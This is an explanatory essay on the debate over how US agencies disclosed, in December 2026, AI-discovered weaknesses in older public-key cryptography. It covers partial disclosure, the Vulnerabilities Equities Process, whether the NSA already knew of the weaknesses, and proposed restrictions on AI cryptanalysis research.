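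## Was it right to warn without naming the affected algorithms?

The agencies didn't say on 2 December which methods had become weaker, and neither did NIST when it promised new retirement dates the next day. The government was telling people to hurry without telling them what to fix first. Supporters of that choice think naming the methods would have helped attackers more than defenders, while critics think withholding the names mainly caused confusion.

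### How disclosure works for a software bug

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits for the maker to release a patch before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The two sides often agree on a deadline, commonly about 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore the report indefinitely. The details stay secret for about as long as the repair takes, and publishing them gives users a reason to install the patch.

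The process can be difficult even when one company is responsible for the code. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke report that Anthropic gave Microsoft early access to its Mythos model so that Microsoft's engineers could find bugs before attackers did. In April alone, the model found 90 critical bugs and 141 important ones in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and the engineers couldn't patch them as fast as they came in. But Microsoft owned the code and could send every customer the same fix.

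Researchers can sometimes disclose a mathematical attack in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company sent its attack on the HAWK signature scheme to the designers in June and told NIST's public mailing list when it released the results in July.

### Why a weakness in mathematics fits badly

HAWK was an easy case because it was still a candidate for a standard, and its designers could fix the problem just by withdrawing it. NIST can retire P-256, but browser makers, certificate authorities, chip designers and phone companies each have to replace it in their own systems. Warning them all privately would mean telling thousands of companies in dozens of countries, and somebody would leak the warning.

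A secret would also have to last much longer. Under the June executive order, agencies have until the end of 2031 to replace signatures on their most important systems, so waiting for them to finish would mean keeping quiet for five years.

Naming a weak cryptographic algorithm also helps attackers more than naming a flawed program does. An attacker who hears that SharePoint has a flaw still has to search an enormous program, but an elliptic curve is only a few lines of public formulas, so an attacker who hears that it has a weakness can start a model working on it the same day.

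The government had roughly four options:

| What it publishes | What defenders can do | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep to the old schedule | Nothing new |
| A warning without a name, as in December | Speed up the whole migration | Some method in use is weaker than people thought |
| The algorithm and the rough cost of an attack | Replace the weak method first | Where to look, and that looking will pay off |
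| The full method | Check the claim and measure the damage | How to carry out the attack |

The public dispute is mostly about whether the agencies should have chosen the third option instead of the second. Hardly anyone is asking for the last one.

### The case for leaving the name out

An organization can start work without knowing which algorithm is affected. It has to find its old cryptography, ask its suppliers about upgrades and move to post-quantum methods whether the weakness is in RSA or in elliptic curves. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute makes the related point that the steps are the same however much urgency the AI companies' disclosure adds.

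Naming an algorithm could even lead some people to choose the wrong replacement. A manager who heard only that P-256 was weak might switch to RSA-2048 and stop there, although a quantum computer would break both.

Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

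The easier the name is to guess, the less protection withholding it gives. Suppose an attacker considers four families of older methods equally likely to be the weak one and needs a month to search each. Finding the attack would take two and a half months on average, compared with one month for an attacker who knows the name, so withholding it would delay the attack by about six weeks.

Now suppose the attacker reads the NSA's inventory list and Google's plans for Chrome, and puts the chance that elliptic curves are affected at 85% and each of the other three families at 5%. An attacker who starts with elliptic curves needs 1.3 months on average, so withholding the name delays the attack by about nine days. These numbers are invented, and an attacker with enough computers could search all four families at once and lose no time. But they show why a name is hard to keep secret when there are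 so few candidates and officials have to give advice about them.

### What the missing name costs defenders

The steps are the same whether or not the algorithm is named, as Dalton's argument suggests, but their order matters a great deal because most organizations can't replace everything at once. Suppose a hospital group has 1,100 devices and certificates to upgrade, 100 of which use the weak algorithm, and can manage 50 a month. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can replace those 100 in two months. Otherwise it may work in an order unrelated to the weakness. The whole job takes 22 months, and the average vulnerable item waits 11.

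The hospital could guess from the public clues that P-256 was affected. But it would then be spending money because of a blog post, which would be hard to justify to a finance director.

Soghoian made the fullest case against the secrecy on 4 December. He wrote that the public, security specialists and policymakers have to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". He believes the people who know the details have promised to keep quiet, and that if they spoke they could lose access to information about the biggest event of their careers. NIST posted its statement late in the day and didn't link to it from its home page or news pages. That left the NSA, which he says much of the field mistrusts, as the most useful source of technical information. He worries that panic will push organizations to rush their migration, which can cause outages.

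Dalton finds a "strange tension" between the NSA's urgent headline and its slow list of tasks, but he doesn't object to the missing name. He calls the added urgency welcome but "slightly alarmist". The NSA could have addressed much of this criticism by changing the headline, without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

### Could outsiders check a secret attack?

Soghoian objects partly because nobody outside the government can test what it says. Britain's NCSC has vouched for the discovery but learned of it from the Americans. There are ways to check such a claim without publishing the attack.

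In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its estimates of the quantum resources needed to attack cryptocurrencies. It published the proof and kept its quantum circuits secret, as sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) recounts. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden object passes a public test without revealing the object. For a circuit, the test might check that it gives correct answers and uses no more than a stated number of qubits.

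The AI companies could try something similar for an attack that runs on ordinary computers. They might prove that a hidden program recovers private keys on a small practice curve in fewer steps than any published method needs. Outsiders could then estimate how much computation the attack would need against P-256. But everyone would learn from the test that the weakness is in elliptic curves, so this only works if the government is willing to name the target.

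A confidential review would reveal less than naming the algorithms. CIRG, the panel that assessed the lattice result, advises on how to disclose a break and notify those affected. Its published assessment covers only the lattice papers. If its members had checked the undisclosed findings and publicly agreed that ordinary users had time to upgrade, many cryptographers would have found that more convincing than the same assurance from the agencies.

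### What happened in the following week

The warning prompted action. Google set its deadline for P-256 the next day, Mozilla announced plans, and Cloudflare and the two AI companies brought their schedules forward. By 8 December there was no public report of anyone using the weaknesses in an attack. Supporters of partial disclosure can fairly count this as a success. Still, the most concrete change of the week, Chrome's, applied to one specific algorithm. Google gave website owners a clear instruction by naming P-256, which the government had been unwilling to do.

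Critics can point to the alarm that followed. Johnson called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described fears online that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin fell sharply. On 5 December, three days after the warning, the two companies had to explain that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public.

The rumours began before the agencies' statement, though. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported online speculation about an AI breakthrough in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Schneier (2026) discussed the same rumours the next day in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* If the government had stayed silent in December, the speculation would have carried on with no official word on how serious the problem was.

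The administration had managed to stay silent for months before the statement. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it had been talking privately with the AI companies since the summer, and the public warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

On 7 December, *The New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. If they are right, the type of cryptography affected became public only five days after the government's warning of 2 December.

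The week's events support the decision to warn early more than the decision not to name the affected algorithms. Attackers can start looking on the strength of a report in *The New York Times*, but a hospital's finance director may need official confirmation before acting. Once Google had singled out P-256, the agencies could have told people to replace 256-bit curves first without revealing much more. The remaining argument for silence is that the agencies may know something outsiders don't, for instance that the attack will soon require few resources or that it affects more than the suspected curves.

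### The government's process for deciding

The United States has a procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws that its agencies find. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different parts of the government. The NSA might want to keep a flaw secret so that it can read a foreign government's messages, while the Commerce Department might want companies to fix it.

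The White House published the current rules in 2017. When an agency finds a flaw that isn't publicly known, it submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies say how the flaw affects them, and a board drawn from several departments decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for now. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence and whether anyone can fix it.

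Soghoian believes the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. His doubt is plausible, because the process best suits flaws in products whose makers can patch them, and a faster way to compute discrete logarithms isn't that kind of flaw. If he is right, the NSA could discover such a method and keep it secret without giving the Commerce Department or the Treasury a say, even though the decision would affect banks and the web.

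The process also wasn't built for findings like those in December, which came from private companies. The government couldn't keep them secret without the companies' help, so it needed an agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI on what to publish. The public hasn't seen the terms.

### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian calls this the question underneath all the others and says only people with access to classified information can answer it. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed a lot about its hacking but very little about its codebreaking.

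Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argued on 4 December that the NSA probably did know of the attack. The agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 but kept P-384 and RSA. Wang suspects that it had found an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves, used it quietly, and told the public only once AI models could find it too.

The 2015 change is weak evidence, because a cautious agency might drop the smaller curve anyway to get a larger safety margin. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the NSA would drop P-256 if it knew of an attack, and a 50% chance if it didn't. Somebody who started with a 10% suspicion should then raise it to about 17%. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

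Other clues fit either story. VandeHei reported that the companies' progress "spooked the NSA", which could mean the agency was surprised or it was about to lose a valuable secret. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called the discovery new, but he could have meant new to the public.

People suspect the NSA because of its history. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random-number generator. In 2007 two researchers showed that anyone who knew a hidden relationship between its parameters could predict its output. NIST announced the generator's removal in 2014, after leaked documents described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography.

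The NSA also supplied the unexplained "seeds" used to generate the parameters of the NIST curves, so some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it got a weak curve. In October 2026 Anthropic reconstructed the seeds from an ordinary random-number generator that started from timestamps. According to Hinchcliffe, its researchers said this made deliberate weakness less plausible but left some questions about where the curves came from. Even if the NSA chose the curves honestly in the 1990s, it could have found an attack on them later.

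No public document or named witness shows whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The answer would matter for policy because, as Soghoian notes, if the NSA kept them secret to exploit them, an earlier disclosure could have prevented a rushed and expensive migration.

The same thing has happened before with a software bug. In April 2014 Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders had no way to check.

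### Should AI companies stop looking?

The argument soon shifted from what to publish to what to research. On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.

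Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published on 7 December, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google had also paused and that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. Under these rules, people in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would get a first look at any important discovery. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

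On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the stories about a pause. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptographic research. Both reports can be accurate, because a request to stop work on one subject would hardly slow AI in general.

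The case for a pause is serious. VandeHei reported that the companies had told the government they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. If so, further research might create a working attack, and intelligence officials worry that China could steal it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and "who sees what when".

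Anthropic and OpenAI made a different argument in their own statement the day before, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Altman's remarks don't quite contradict this, since the government could control who sees a discovery without stopping anyone from looking for one. The companies have also accepted some limits, including restrictions on how customers use their models.

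OpenAI's reported replication somewhat supports their argument. It came within a month or two of Anthropic's discovery, which suggests that a capable laboratory can find the weakness fairly quickly, although OpenAI may have heard that a weakness existed. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause would use up most of that lead, at least in this field.

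Geller (2026) reported on 7 December, in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that leading companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Requiring clearances would also shut out many of the people best able to help. A Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

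The proposed first look makes the gap in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process more important. The NSA breaks codes, so it would have an interest in delaying publication of some of the weaknesses companies brought to it. If the process doesn't cover mathematics, no other department would have a guaranteed say in how long the delay lasted. A fixed deadline would limit the danger, though a mathematical weakness might need longer than the 90 days common for software.

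A broad pause would also stop companies from testing the replacement algorithms. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is in the middle of moving to new algorithms. Any weakness a model finds in ML-KEM this winter will be far easier to deal with than one it finds in 2032, when banks, browsers and the military all depend on ML-KEM.
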